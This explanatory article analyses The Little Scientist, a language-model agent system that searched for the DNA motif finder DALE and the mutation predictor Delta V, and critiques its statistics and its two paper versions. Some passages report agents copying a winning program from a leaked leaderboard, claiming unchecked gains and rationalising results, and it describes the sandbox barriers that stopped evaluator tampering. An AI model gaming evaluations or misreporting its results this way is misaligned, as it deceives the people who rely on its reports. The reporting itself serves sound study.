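# The Little Scientist: an AI agent that writes bioinformatics algorithms by following the scientific method

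## What The Little Scientist is, and the terms needed to follow it

The Little Scientist is a software system in which a language model follows the scientific method to write algorithms for bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data. For each change to an algorithm, the model states a hypothesis, predicts the resulting score and writes the code. An automatic test runs the code, and the model compares the result with its prediction before proposing the next change. *The Little Scientist* (Travis Smith, 2026) describes the system and the two algorithms it produced, DALE, which finds short patterns in DNA, and Delta V, which predicts how mutations affect proteins.

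Smith is an independent researcher and data scientist on São Miguel in the Azores who claims no expertise in bioinformatics or structural biology. The Little Scientist uses GLM-4.7, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, without further training. The model runs as an agent, which means it uses tools in a loop to read files, write code and act on results. The main agent, called the Scientist agent, proposes and codes one change to the algorithm per iteration. When progress stalls, the Kuhn agent takes a turn with a new assumption and an analogy from another field. Smith named it after Thomas Kuhn, whose book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) contrasted routine research inside an accepted framework with the rare moments when scientists replace the framework. The scaffold is the set of prompts, required steps and memory files that make an agent follow the scientific method.

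The project was small. The search for DALE ran, with breaks, from 30 May to 29 July 2026, and the search for Delta V ran from 29 July to 6 August. In the first version of the paper, Smith counted 704 million tokens for both searches. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, often a short word or a piece of one. At public prices, the tokens cost about $472, and renting one virtual machine with two processor cores added $21.

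### Two versions of one paper

Smith posted the first version on 18 August 2026, presenting both algorithms and arguing that explicit hypotheses and detailed feedback had made the search efficient. Smith conceded that the contribution of each part of the system was unknown, because the parts had been added one after another as problems came up, and estimated that a proper test would take billions of tokens. On 22 August, Smith preregistered a controlled test, which means recording the design and planned analysis in advance. On 4 September, before the results were out, *Une IA invente des algorithmes en suivant la méthode scientifique* (Adrien, 2026) introduced the system on the French science site Techno-Science, which ran the story in five languages. The second version followed on 5 November under a new title. It keeps DALE, drops the Delta V study and reverses the explanation of why the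 system worked, because the scientific-method steps did not help in the controlled test and mostly lowered the score.

Adrien followed the first version closely, including Delta V's first place on a public ranking and DALE's lead over the standard tool. The English text at Techno-Science credits "the researchers", although the paper has one author, and it omits Smith's admission that nobody had yet tested the parts separately. Readers who know the system only from that coverage have an account of its success that Smith has since reversed.

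### Transcription factors, ChIP-seq and motifs

DNA is a long chain of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Genes are stretches of this chain that a cell can copy, usually to make a protein, and the cell does not use all of them all the time. Transcription factors (TFs) are proteins that bind DNA and regulate gene activity. Each TF tends to bind where the DNA contains a particular short pattern, called its motif, which is often six to twenty letters long. The DNA does not have to match the motif exactly, since one position may almost always hold a G while the next can hold nearly any letter.

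Biologists locate the binding sites of a TF with ChIP-seq (chromatin immunoprecipitation followed by sequencing). They treat cells with a chemical that fixes proteins to the DNA they are touching, break the DNA into fragments, and use an antibody against the TF to pull out the fragments attached to it. Then they read the letters of those fragments and find where in the genome each one came from. The fragments pile up around the places where the TF was bound. Each pile is called a peak, and its highest point gives the approximate location of a binding site.

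A peak shows roughly where the TF was, but not which letters it was bound to. Smith took data on 132 TFs from ENCODE, a public catalogue of such experiments. All the data came from K562, a line of human leukaemia cells. For each TF there are about 200 stretches of DNA, each 500 letters long and centred on a peak. The motif-finding algorithm receives the middle 100 letters of every stretch and has to find what they have in common. It is not given the motif's length, its position in each stretch, or which of the two DNA strands carries it, and some stretches may not contain it. Biologists call this problem *de novo* motif discovery and have been writing programs for it for three decades, including MEME (1994) and STREME (2021), the two Smith used for comparison.

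Because the fit is loose, a plain string of letters makes a poor description of a motif. Motif-finding programs return a position weight matrix (PWM) instead, a table giving the probability of A, C, G and T at each position. Here is an invented one for a motif of four positions:

| Position | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
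| 3 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The motif has a strong preference for T in the first position and G in the second, and a somewhat weaker one for A in the third. The fourth position is padding. All four letters are equally likely there, so it carries no information about where the TF binds.

A program can use the matrix to score any piece of DNA of the same length. For each position it divides the probability of the observed letter under the motif by the frequency of that letter in ordinary DNA, takes the logarithm, and adds up the results:

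$$S = \sum_{j} \log_2 \frac{p_{j}(b_j)}{q(b_j)}$$

Here $b_j$ is the letter at position $j$, $p_j(b_j)$ is its probability in the table, and $q(b_j)$ is its background frequency, which in this example is 0.25 for every letter. TGAC scores about 5.0. TGTC scores 2.2, because the T in third place has a probability of only 0.10. A piece with the wrong letter in each of the first three positions scores about −6.0. For a longer sequence, the program can slide the matrix along the sequence and keep the best score.

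### AUROC, and the choice of controls

Smith judges a motif by how well its matrix separates DNA that the TF bound from DNA that serves as a control. The measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and it has a simpler meaning than its name suggests. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bound sequence scores above a randomly chosen control; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Take three bound sequences and three controls, much shorter than real ones, and score them with the matrix above:

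| Sequence | Group | Best match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCTGACGT | Bound | TGAC | 5.0 |
| ATTGAGCC | Bound | TGAG | 5.0 |
| CGGATCCA | Bound | GGAT | 0.9 |
| AATGTCCG | Control | TGTC | 2.2 |
| CCTCTTCC | Control | TCTT | −1.9 |
| GCCACCTT | Control | CCAC | −3.2 |

There are nine ways to pair a bound sequence with a control. The first two bound sequences score higher than all three controls, which makes six wins. The third scores higher than two controls but lower than AATGTCCG, which happens to contain a near match to the motif. That makes eight wins out of nine, an AUROC of 0.89. A tie would count as half a win. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score would not change the AUROC. In the first version, Smith gives DALE a mean AUROC of 0.842, averaged over 132 TFs, each with its own motif and controls.

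The number depends heavily on the controls. If the bound sequences are rich in G and C and the controls are not, a matrix that simply favours G and C would score well without capturing any motif. Smith used two sets of controls in the first version. Shuffled negatives are the bound sequences scrambled in a way that preserves the counts of neighbouring letter pairs, which keeps the overall composition but mostly removes the motif. Genomic negatives are sequences from random places in the human genome, matched for length and distribution across the chromosomes. Smith regards the genomic set as more realistic because real DNA is full of natural patterns that scrambling destroys.

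A high AUROC also doesn't prove that a program has found the right motif. Two TFs often bind side by side, and a matrix describing the neighbour's motif can separate bound sequences from controls nearly as well, so biologists also compare a new matrix with catalogues of known motifs.

Delta V addresses a separate problem, predicting how mutations affect proteins, and is tested on its own benchmark. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a mutation that swaps one amino acid for another may ruin a protein, leave it unharmed or occasionally improve it. ProteinGym, a public benchmark, collects 217 laboratory experiments in which biologists measured the effects of many such swaps. Programs must rank each protein's mutants without seeing the measurements, and in the first version Delta V ranks first.

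### The systems it departs from

The Little Scientist is one of a family of systems in which a language model proposes programs, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones become the starting material for the next round. This method can work even when the model is wrong most of the time, provided the test takes little compute and programs can't easily score well without solving the problem.

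FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, applied it to mathematics. The language model rewrites short pieces of code, and FunSearch selects which ones to keep using a single number, the score. To avoid getting stuck on one mediocre idea, it keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands. It periodically clears the weakest islands and refills them with surviving programs from the others. AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at the same company presented in 2025, extended the approach from short functions to entire codebases in several programming languages, and can pursue more than one objective at once. According to Smith's summary, it matched or beat the best known solution on about three quarters of more than 50 mathematical problems and set a new record on about a fifth. It also produced the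 first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. Both systems are evolutionary in a fairly literal sense, with populations, variation and selection.

The direct inspiration for The Little Scientist was a simpler program, autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In Karpathy's (2026) description, an agent works overnight on the code that trains a small language model. It changes the code, trains for five minutes, keeps the change if the result has improved or discards it if not, and starts again. The human writes the agent's instructions in a text file instead of editing the training code. Autoresearch has one version of the code rather than islands, and improves it step by step, which programmers call hill-climbing. Smith's reference list dates autoresearch to 2025, but Karpathy signed the project's description in March 2026,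 less than three months before Smith's own search began.

Smith kept Karpathy's loop and changed what happens inside it. The objection to evolutionary search in the first version is that a single score gives no hint of where to look next, so a system like FunSearch needs a very large number of trials. Smith bet that an agent would need far fewer if it had to explain in advance why a change should help and then received the result for each test case separately. For example, if a change raises the score on 40 cases and lowers it on 12 that share some feature, the agent can aim its next change at that feature. On this view, a failed prediction is also useful, because it rules out a line of reasoning as well as a piece of code. Smith acknowledged that each of the Scientist agent's experiments has to wait for the result of the one before, whereas islands can evolve side by side on many machines.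 The wait matters little here because a test takes seconds, but it would matter a great deal if a test took hours.

In support of the bet, Smith wrote in the first version that the DALE search took about 2,100 runs of the agents, while FunSearch generated about 2,000,000 programs for a single mathematical construction. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two systems worked on unrelated problems and the units differ. One FunSearch program is a short function, while one run of Smith's agents used 106,000 tokens on average. Evolutionary search also doesn't always need millions of attempts. ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system that Robert Lange and colleagues presented in 2025 and that Smith also cites, produced record solutions to several problems with as few as 150 samples. A fair comparison would have run an evolutionary system on the motif problem itself, which Smith acknowledged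 not having done.

The bet also combined detailed feedback with a requirement to write down a hypothesis, though an agent can receive the feedback without the requirement. Smith suspected in the first version that the detailed feedback might be "the greatest single lever for progress", because language models can already reason without anyone enforcing the steps.

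## How the two agents work: the prediction cycle and the change of approach

The Scientist agent works in short turns. In each turn, a scheduler starts the agent, which makes one change to the algorithm and then stops. The agent remembers nothing from one turn to the next, so anything it has learned must be in files that it rereads. In the first version of the paper, Smith specifies what the agent must read and write, and in what order.

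### One iteration, step by step

The agent first reads the current best version of the algorithm, the diagnostics from the latest test (a report of the results for each TF), the log of past experiments, and its own notes. It then writes a hypothesis about what is limiting the score and what would raise it.

Next, it must save a predicted AUROC range to a file before it writes any code. A language model can give a plausible reason for almost any result after seeing it, and a range saved in advance makes a mismatch harder to explain away.

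The prediction is one of seven fields in the plan. The others are the hypothesis, the code change, the expected mechanism (why the change should work), a falsification criterion (a result that would count against the hypothesis), a reference to earlier work and the reconciliation, which is added later. The mechanism and the falsification criterion guard against mistaking a lucky gain for support for the hypothesis. Suppose the agent expects the score to rise because the program will pick shorter motifs. If the score rises but the motifs stay the same length, the change may be worth keeping, but the hypothesis was wrong.

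The agent then edits the code and checks that the edit matches the hypothesis. Next, it tests the new code on four or five TFs, which takes seconds. If the code fails, the agent can try again. If it passes, the agent's turn ends, and a script outside the agent's control runs the full test on 15 TFs. If the score improves, the script saves the new version with the hypothesis, the gain and the edited lines. Otherwise, it restores the old version.

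The agent reconciles its prediction with the result at the start of the next turn, because the full result doesn't exist until the current turn is over. In a worksheet that shows its earlier statements beside the actual result, it explains the difference and draws its next hypothesis from that explanation.

### The memory files

Two files store the agent's experience between turns. A script adds an entry to the first, history.jsonl, after every iteration. In the DNA search, each entry held the hypothesis, the predicted range, the reconciliation, an analysis of patterns, the proposed change, the quick-test results and any obstacles. It also included the run number, score, verdict and details for each TF. The agent can use this log to avoid ideas that have already failed.

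Smith describes these entries as the full seven-step plan, but they don't match the plan's seven fields. The expected mechanism, the falsification criterion and the reference to earlier work are missing, unless the agent wrote them inside another field. If they are absent, the agent can look up in a later turn what it predicted earlier, but not what would have proved the prediction wrong.

The agent writes the other file, causal_model.md, itself. The file works like a lab notebook, where each entry records what the agent tested, the score and what the result meant. In the protein search, the agent had to record facts and observations but leave out conclusions. A script keeps only the last ten entries to limit how much text the model has to read.

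The productive phase of the DALE search had about 64 evaluated iterations, so by the end of it the notebook's ten entries covered less than a sixth of them. A lesson about long motifs would drop out of the notebook ten iterations after the agent wrote it down, and the agent could then recover it only from the much longer log.

### Why Smith forced each step

Simply telling the model to follow the scientific method didn't work. Smith reports that the first version of the agent wrote its hypothesis after the fact, skipped the prediction, or rationalised surprising results. Smith then gave the agent a numbered list of mandatory steps, most of which produce a file, and calls this approach "walking the dog". Smith based the diagnosis on watching a search that also had other faults, including a poor benchmark and missing diagnostics. A later controlled test by Smith found no gain in score from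 the steps.

Other agents have shown the same habit. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research tasks, includes a run in which the agent wrote that returns "should improve substantially" when they were close to zero. Later it said its pipeline was in a strong state with an average return of about 17, against 3,395 for the baseline. It made each statement after changing code or launching a job, without checking anything. When results were poor, agents in these tests blamed the settings or the length of training and didn't question the approach.

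Smith best illustrates the purpose of the steps with CTCF, a TF with a long motif (19 letters in JASPAR, a public catalogue). The agent had introduced adaptive width, which lets the program choose a motif length for each TF, and predicted that the AUROC for CTCF would rise by 0.01 to 0.02. Instead, the AUROC fell by 0.03. In its reconciliation, the agent attributed the drop to the scoring function, which penalises long motifs when the controls are shuffled sequences.

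The reconciliation suggests that adaptive width may be fine and that the penalty on long motifs may be the problem. If the agent had only a score, the obvious move would be to drop adaptive width. Instead, it could test the explanation by keeping adaptive width and weakening the penalty. If CTCF recovers, the explanation has some support. This is why Smith argues that a wrong prediction, once reconciled, narrows the search more than a correct one does.

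The explanation may be wrong, because it comes from the same model that got the prediction wrong. A drop of 0.03 would also fit a program that picked a bad length for CTCF, or one that settled on a neighbouring TF's motif. The explanation is only a hypothesis until the agent runs the follow-up experiment. If the agent records it in the notebook as a finding before then, later turns will build on an untested claim.

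Smith also uses statistics to argue that the agent learns from failure. In the first version, 65% of runs reversed the direction of the previous change in score, and successive changes had a correlation of −0.45. Score changes were five to six times larger after large failures than after small changes. Smith interprets this as the agent making large corrections as it searches.

But completely unconnected attempts would give almost the same numbers. Let $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ be three scores drawn independently, each with variance $\sigma^2$. The two changes share the middle score, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

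$$\operatorname{corr}(X_2 - X_1,\; X_3 - X_2) = \frac{-\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = -0.5$$

Reversals also arise easily by chance. Three different scores can come in six orders, and in four of them the second score is the highest or the lowest, so scores in random order reverse direction 67% of the time. The large rebounds don't require learning either, because the script restores the old version after a failed change, and the next attempt starts from good code whether or not the agent has understood what went wrong. The agent may still be learning, since this much noise could hide a slow improvement, but Smith's figures are not evidence that it is.

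### How good the predictions were

The second version provides better evidence on this point because Smith checked its predictions against the results. Depending on the experimental condition, 32 to 61% of the actual scores fell inside the predicted range. Most of the predictions that missed were too optimistic, and the predictions did not get more accurate as a run went on.

The hit rate is hard to interpret without the width of the ranges. An agent that always predicted an AUROC between 0.5 and 1 would hardly ever be wrong, and would learn nothing from being right. The lack of improvement is a bigger problem. In the first version, Smith had expected the reconciliations to add up to "an increasingly accurate causal model of the benchmark", which should make later predictions better than earlier ones. The agent might be learning despite its flat record if the easy gains come first and later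 results are harder to predict, but that possibility is not evidence that it is learning.

Improvement matters a great deal here because the predictions are useful only for what the agent learns by comparing them with the results. Where experiments are slow or expensive, predictions also help decide which ones to run. The Little Scientist tests whatever the agent proposes, so even good predictions don't reduce the number of tests.

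The optimism is easier to explain, because the agent proposes changes it expects to help and most changes don't. By the first version's count, 17 of about 64 evaluated iterations in the productive phase of the DALE search beat the best score so far. If an agent predicts a gain every time, most of its predictions will be too high, even if it doesn't favor its own ideas.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, studied a task very close to the Scientist agent's. They had language models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, ran the changed programs, and asked five models to predict each new score from the code, the old score and the proposed change. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached an R² of 0.49, meaning that the actual outcomes accounted for about half of the variation in its predictions. GLM-5.3, a later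 model in the same series as Smith's GLM-4.7, reached 0.18. The models were better at predicting whether the score would rise or fall. GLM-5.3 was correct for 72% of the changes, and the five models ranged from 69% to 82%.

All five models also underestimated the effects of changes. For GLM-5.3, an actual effect of two units corresponded to a predicted effect of about half a unit. This is compatible with Smith's finding, though the two may look opposed, because the models underestimated losses as well as gains. A model that predicts small effects, and is asked only about changes meant as improvements, will keep predicting small gains and will be too optimistic whenever a change does harm, as in the CTCF prediction.

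Bansal and colleagues also found no sign that models' predictions were more optimistic for ideas the models had written themselves. They didn't test GLM models as authors, so the result may not apply to Smith's agent, but it makes selection a more likely cause of the optimism than a bias toward the agent's own ideas.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, found that a model can learn to predict better from its own past experiments. They gave Claude Opus 5 records of earlier experiments in AI training and inference and asked it to rank new ones by their likely gain. Across five research settings, the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings rose from 0.506 without the records to 0.774 with them, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. In one setting, 34 records raised it from 0.48 to 0.62. More reasoning helped far less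 than more records. In another setting, increasing reasoning effort from low to maximum raised the correlation from 0.609 to 0.648, while adding the records at low effort raised it to 0.892.

This is hard to reconcile with the flat prediction record of Smith's agent, which also had a log of its own experiments. The two studies used different models and different measures, and ranking changes correctly is easier than predicting a numeric range that contains the result. The difference in baselines may matter more. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, every change within a setting started from the same baseline program. In Smith's loop, the baseline moves each time the script accepts an improvement, so a change that helped an early version may do nothing for a later one, or hurt it. Wang and colleagues report a failure of this kind with a variant of Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights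 during training, in a setting where the baseline already used Muon. A simple statistical method predicted a gain because most of the similar changes recorded in other settings had helped, but the score got worse.

Laboratory experiments are harder still to predict. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could rank the outcomes of real experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. The agents could search the web, install software and run computations for up to eight hours. The best agent's rankings had an average correlation of 0.478 with the measured order, and the worst agent's 0.227. A smaller GLM-5.3 model was in the lower group of agents, which all scored 0.315 or lower. Raising GPT-6 Astra from medium to maximum effort made its runs almost five times as long but didn't raise its score. The agents' rankings agreed more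 with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33), which suggests that models from different companies make many of the same errors.

Models are also poor at judging when their predictions are reliable. In *SciPredict* (2026), human experts were right about 80% of the time on experiments they considered predictable and about 5% of the time on those they considered unpredictable. The models could not tell the two kinds of experiment apart. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), three coding agents overestimated their chances of success on tasks that they completed 22 to 35% of the time. The width of a range predicted by Smith's agent may therefore be a poor indicator of how well founded the prediction is, because a model that can't tell good grounds from bad ones will write narrow ranges for both.

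### The Kuhn agent

In the first version, Smith has the Kuhn agent start after a fixed number of iterations in a row without improvement, typically seven to ten. The Kuhn agent runs on the same model as the Scientist agent and also writes code, but it is given different material to read.

The prompt leaves out the log of past experiments and some of the Scientist agent's working notes. Smith's tentative reason is that a language model continues in the same vein as the text it is given. If that text describes forty attempts to refine one idea, the forty-first attempt will probably refine it too. In place of the log, the prompt contains a pair of items that Smith's system generated at random beforehand: a new assumption about the problem and an inspiration from an unrelated field.

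Smith's example comes from the protein task. The assumption is that predictions for single mutations carry over to proteins with several mutations, with no allowance for the mutations affecting each other. The inspiration is architecture, particularly how buildings bear loads, how spare supports protect them, and how they can fail gracefully. A building with spare columns may stand after losing one and collapse after losing two, just as a protein may survive either of two mutations but not both. An agent that took this analogy seriously might therefore reject the assumption and add a correction for combined mutations. Predictions for combined mutations were a real weakness at the time, since the task's diagnostics gave a correlation of 0.563 for single mutants and 0.385 for double mutants.

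The idea comes from Thomas Kuhn's account of how scientists replace an accepted framework, which he called a paradigm. Results that don't fit the paradigm accumulate, scientists lose confidence in it, and eventually a new one replaces it. Kuhn also remarked that the people who introduce a new paradigm are usually young or new to the field, which is a fair precedent for not showing the agent the log.

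The parallel is loose, though, at least as Smith describes the Kuhn agent in one part of the first version. There, the agent gets a random suggestion and no record of past failures, whereas Kuhn's scientists know exactly which results don't fit, and a new paradigm wins partly by explaining them. Elsewhere in the same version, Smith writes that the agent studied the accumulated failures and based its new approach on them. The agent may have worked differently at different times, but the explanation for any success would be quite different depending on whether it had seen the failures.

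*Rehearse* (2026), a study of agents that improve code in a loop like Karpathy's, provides independent support for withholding the log. It describes a "confidence cliff", where an agent's judgement about what to try next becomes more committed and less reliable as the loop collects successes. But its remedy is almost the reverse of Smith's. It stores past outcomes and retrieves the ones most similar to each new idea, and a model ranks the candidate ideas before the loop runs the best one. This fits the results of Wang and colleagues, where records of past experiments made predictions much better, and suggests that a long log may contain what an agent needs to judge its next approach even if it also traps the agent in the current one.

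### Did the Kuhn agent help?

In the first version, Smith credits the Kuhn agent with the idea on which all of DALE is based. Between 12 and 15 July the agent ran 63 times, used 33.5 million tokens, and proposed that the program start by counting short words. The program lists every string of a given length in the bound sequences, counts how often each occurs, and uses the common ones as first drafts of a motif. Smith writes that the search would have had no productive phase without this shift. On the protein task, Smith credits the agent with the approach that became the foundation of Delta V. Techno-Science repeated the claim that the change of perspective had contributed in both cases.

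The details of the DALE story aren't very consistent. Smith describes the algorithm's starting point in May as a basic frequency-counting approach, so counting words was hardly new to the search. It wasn't new to the field either, since established motif finders already enumerate words. The rise in the quick-test score from 0.312 to 0.565 should show the idea's value, but Smith attributes it in one passage to choosing starting words by frequency and in another to replacing the artificial test data with real data. In Smith's table of the system's development, the score is 0.794 both in the row before the Kuhn agent joins and in the row after. Smith says the agent's contribution can't be separated out, because other changes were under way at the same time.

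On the protein task, the Kuhn agent made 35 runs over 48 hours. The system accepted three, and none set a new best score. The Scientist agent made 101 runs in 42 hours, with 29 accepted and five new bests. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because an agent whose job is to open up new approaches could be valuable even if its first attempts score badly and the other agent refines them. But the Kuhn agent also accounted for 95.7 million of the 475 million tokens used on the task, about a fifth, over what Smith's token table lists as 104 runs.

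Even the number of accepted improvements changes from one part of the first version to another:

| Task | Where the count appears | Accepted improvements | Credited to the Kuhn agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA motifs | Case for the Kuhn agent | 10 | 1 |
| DNA motifs | Search statistics | 17 | No breakdown |
| Proteins | Case for the Kuhn agent | 2 | 1 |
| Proteins | Search statistics | 24 | No breakdown |
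| Proteins | Efficiency comparison | 32 | 3 |

Some of these may count different things, such as all accepted changes or only the major ones. The choice of count matters a lot for the protein task, where the Kuhn agent was responsible for half of the improvements by one count and fewer than one in ten by another.

Chance could also make it look as though the agent rescued a stalled search. In the productive DALE phase, about one iteration in four succeeded. At that rate, the chance that any seven given iterations all fail is around 12%, if each is independent of the others. A search of 64 iterations is likely to include at least one streak of that length even if the search isn't stuck. The next success would then have come anyway, but a Kuhn turn that happened to precede it would seem to have caused it.

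In the second version, Smith reverses the earlier judgement and calls the Kuhn agent inessential. That may well be right, but nobody has tested it directly. The controlled experiment compares several conditions, each run ten times, and none in the published table removes only the Kuhn agent. A proper test would also have to separate the three ways a Kuhn turn differs from an ordinary one: the missing log, the new assumption and the borrowed analogy. A stalled search might recover just as well if the Scientist agent took one turn without its log.

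## The evaluator, and how the search went from stalled to productive

A validation script, not the Scientist agent, determines whether a new program is better than the old one. It runs the full test on 15 TFs once the program has passed the quick test on four or five. The script keeps every accepted program in a version-controlled repository, which also records the differences between versions, so it can always roll back a failed change.

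The full test is needed because a handful of TFs is a small sample. If one TF gains 0.05 and no others improve, the mean rises by 0.01 with five TFs and by about 0.003 with 15. The problem is smaller with 15 but remains, because the search keeps whatever helps on those particular TFs. In the second version, Smith describes the 15 as DALE's weakest cases, chosen on purpose, so they are at least not an easy sample.

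The candidate program runs in a sandbox that blocks access to files and the network, so it can't look up the right motif in a catalogue such as JASPAR during the test. It receives the bound sequences as function arguments and returns PWMs.

A separate barrier prevents the agent that writes the program from changing the evaluator, seeing which sequences are bound and which are controls, or altering the test data. The precaution is reasonable given what happened in the later controlled test. Smith discloses in the second version that a data leak let two agents read the study's own leaderboard, and that both submitted copies of a winning program they found there.

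### What the agent learns from a test

After each full test, the script writes a report with five kinds of diagnostic:

| Diagnostic | What the agent sees |
|---|---|
| AUROC summary | The mean, the best, the worst and the mean of the lowest quarter |
| Speed | The average running time and a speed bonus for each TF |
| Motif widths | How many TFs received a motif of each length |
| Comparison with STREME | Every TF where the program's motif and STREME's differ by more than two letters in length, with the AUROC |
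| Weakest TFs | The five lowest AUROCs, with motif length and running time |

Smith gives this example of the comparison: "SP1: ours=17 vs STREME=7 (auroc=0.682)". SP1 is a TF that binds DNA rich in G and C, typically around the letters GGGCGG. STREME's motif for SP1 was 7 letters long, long enough to fit GGGCGG. The motif from the agent's program was 17 letters long, and the resulting matrix separated bound sequences from controls poorly.

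Extra positions can do harm even when they carry almost no information. Suppose the true probability of each letter at a padding position is 0.25, but chance differences in the data produce estimates of 0.30, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.25. Depending on the letter, the position then adds 0.26 to a sequence's score, subtracts 0.32 or adds nothing. Ten such positions typically shift the score up or down by about 0.7, for reasons unrelated to SP1.

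From an AUROC of 0.682 alone, an agent could tell only that SP1 is a hard case. The two lengths suggest a fault in the program, which may affect other TFs too. In Smith's example of the width report, the program chose 17 letters, the longest length allowed, for eight of the 15 TFs. An agent that reads both lines might penalise long motifs or make the program try several lengths.

The line is still only a clue, because SP1 could be difficult at any motif length. Shuffled negatives keep the composition of the bound sequences, and a shuffled sequence full of G and C will often contain something close to GGGCGG by chance. To find out whether length is the problem, the agent would have to force a shorter motif and run the test again.

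### Phase 1: two weeks without progress

The search began on 30 May 2026 without most of these arrangements. Both versions of the paper contain much the same history of the search. In Phase 1, which ended on 13 June, the scheduler started the agent 1,588 times and the agent used 97.6 million tokens. Only 236 of its programs reached evaluation, about one for every seven starts.

The benchmark at this stage consisted of 12 synthetic test cases, scored with a measure that Smith abbreviates as nCC. In motif finding, this normally stands for the nucleotide correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the predicted binding sites cover exactly the right letters and about 0 when they overlap the real ones no better than chance. The agent tended to rewrite the whole algorithm at once and often broke parts that had worked. Smith paused the search after the best score had stayed at 0.664 for 49 attempts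 in a row.

The starting program had scored 0.662 on synthetic data. Smith calls that figure an AUROC, so it may be on another scale. If the scales are the same, the score had risen by 0.002 after 97.6 million tokens.

Smith then found that a cleanup script had been deleting the evaluator's diagnostic report on each test case before the agent could read it. The agent saw only the overall score, so it could tell that a rewrite had made things worse, but not which cases did worse or what they had in common. Smith also concluded that success on the artificial cases was a poor predictor of success on real DNA, so even with the reports, the agent would have been optimizing for the wrong goal.

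### The overhaul and the early gains

Between 22 June and 19 July, Smith made five changes:

1. Real ChIP-seq data for 15 TFs, scored by AUROC, replaced the synthetic benchmark.
2. A new prompt required the seven-field plan.
3. The decisions to evaluate, commit and roll back moved out of the agent's reach.
4. The diagnostics reached the agent.
5. The Kuhn agent joined the search.

The first 11 experiments under the new arrangements produced two large gains. The score rose from 0.312 to 0.565 when the program began choosing its starting words by how often they occurred instead of by their enrichment ratio. It then rose to 0.709 when the program began searching over motif lengths, which dealt with the excessive widths. Smith reports that the agent now cited earlier experiments and made targeted edits.

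The starting score of 0.312 is strange for an AUROC because it is well below chance, meaning the program would rank controls above bound sequences most of the time. Perhaps the program was failing outright on some TFs. The score may also have included something besides AUROC, since the diagnostics include a speed bonus. If it was a plain AUROC, the jump to 0.565 took the program from worse than guessing to slightly better, which looks more like fixing a fault than discovering a good method.

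### Phase 2: the search that produced DALE

Phase 2 ran from 19 to 29 July and took 500 starts and 97.9 million tokens. About 64 programs reached evaluation, and 17 of them improved on the best score so far. The best score was 0.794 on 19 July, passed 0.817 on 28 July and reached 0.846 on 29 July. The program that became DALE came from this phase.

Progress was uneven, although Smith calls it rapid. The score was already 0.794 on the first day. It rose by 0.023 over the next nine days and by another 0.029 on the last day.

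The scores of 0.664 and 0.846 can't be compared directly, because the first comes from 12 artificial cases and the second from real ChIP-seq data, with a different measure of success. Smith attributes the gap between the phases entirely to the infrastructure, which encourages readers to see one continuous improvement. In the first version, a table of the system's development puts both scores in one column, where the score appears to fall from 0.664 to 0.565 as soon as real data is used. This doesn't necessarily mean the program became worse, since the test had changed. The table also labels 0.846 as a peak on the 5-TF quick test. Smith gives DALE's score across all 132 TFs as 0.842.

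The success rates have a similar weakness. Smith compares the rate for all of Phase 2, 26.6% (17 of about 64), with the rate for only the last 49 evaluated attempts of Phase 1, which was 0%. The first version reports 17 improvements in about 300 attempts over the full search, or 5.7%, which is hardly different from the roughly 5% that Smith considers typical of evolutionary methods.

### Compute and cost

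| Part of the search | Starts | Tokens | Average per start | Active days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 1,588 | 97.6 million | 61,000 | 13 |
| Kuhn agent | 63 | 33.5 million | 531,000 | 3 |
| Phase 2 | 500 | 97.9 million | 196,000 | 10 |
| Total | 2,151 | 229.0 million | 106,000 | 26 |

The new arrangements increased the number of tokens used per evaluated program from about 0.4 million in Phase 1 to 1.5 million in Phase 2. The share of starts that led to an evaluated program fell slightly, from about one in seven to one in eight.

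The search was cheap. The first version gives a cost of $472 for both tasks, of which about $154 was for the DNA task, based on its share of the tokens. In the second version, Smith puts the cost of the DNA search more loosely at a few hundred dollars. Neither figure includes the rented machine or Smith's own time over the two months.

It is less certain how many runs and tokens it took to reach the best program. Smith writes that the top score came at run 52, after about 10.2 million tokens, and that the other 448 runs only confirmed that no further gain was possible. But Smith also identifies the best program as run 50 and dates it to 29 July, the last day of the phase. If the runs were evenly spaced, the 52nd of 500 would have started on the second day.

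A mix-up of units would explain this. If the run number counts evaluated programs, of which there were about 64, a number near 50 belongs late in the phase. The figure of 10.2 million is 52 times the average cost of a start. Fifty-two evaluated programs would have cost about 80 million tokens, nearly eight times as much. (In yet another passage, the final algorithm is run 118, which fits neither count of the best run.)

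Smith estimates that applying the system to a new field would take about 100 million tokens and two weeks, reasoning that Phase 1 and the Kuhn agent's runs were spent finding out what the system lacked. This is probably optimistic, because a new field needs a new benchmark, and the choice of benchmark was one of the main things that went wrong in Phase 1.

### Why the history cannot show which change mattered

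The first version's conflicting accounts of the rise to 0.565 extend to the next gain as well, and there are three of them:

| Gain | Account of the overhaul | Development table | Discussion of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.312 to 0.565 | Starting words chosen by frequency | Real benchmark data | Restored diagnostics |
| 0.565 to 0.709 | Search over motif lengths | Seven-field plan | Restored diagnostics |

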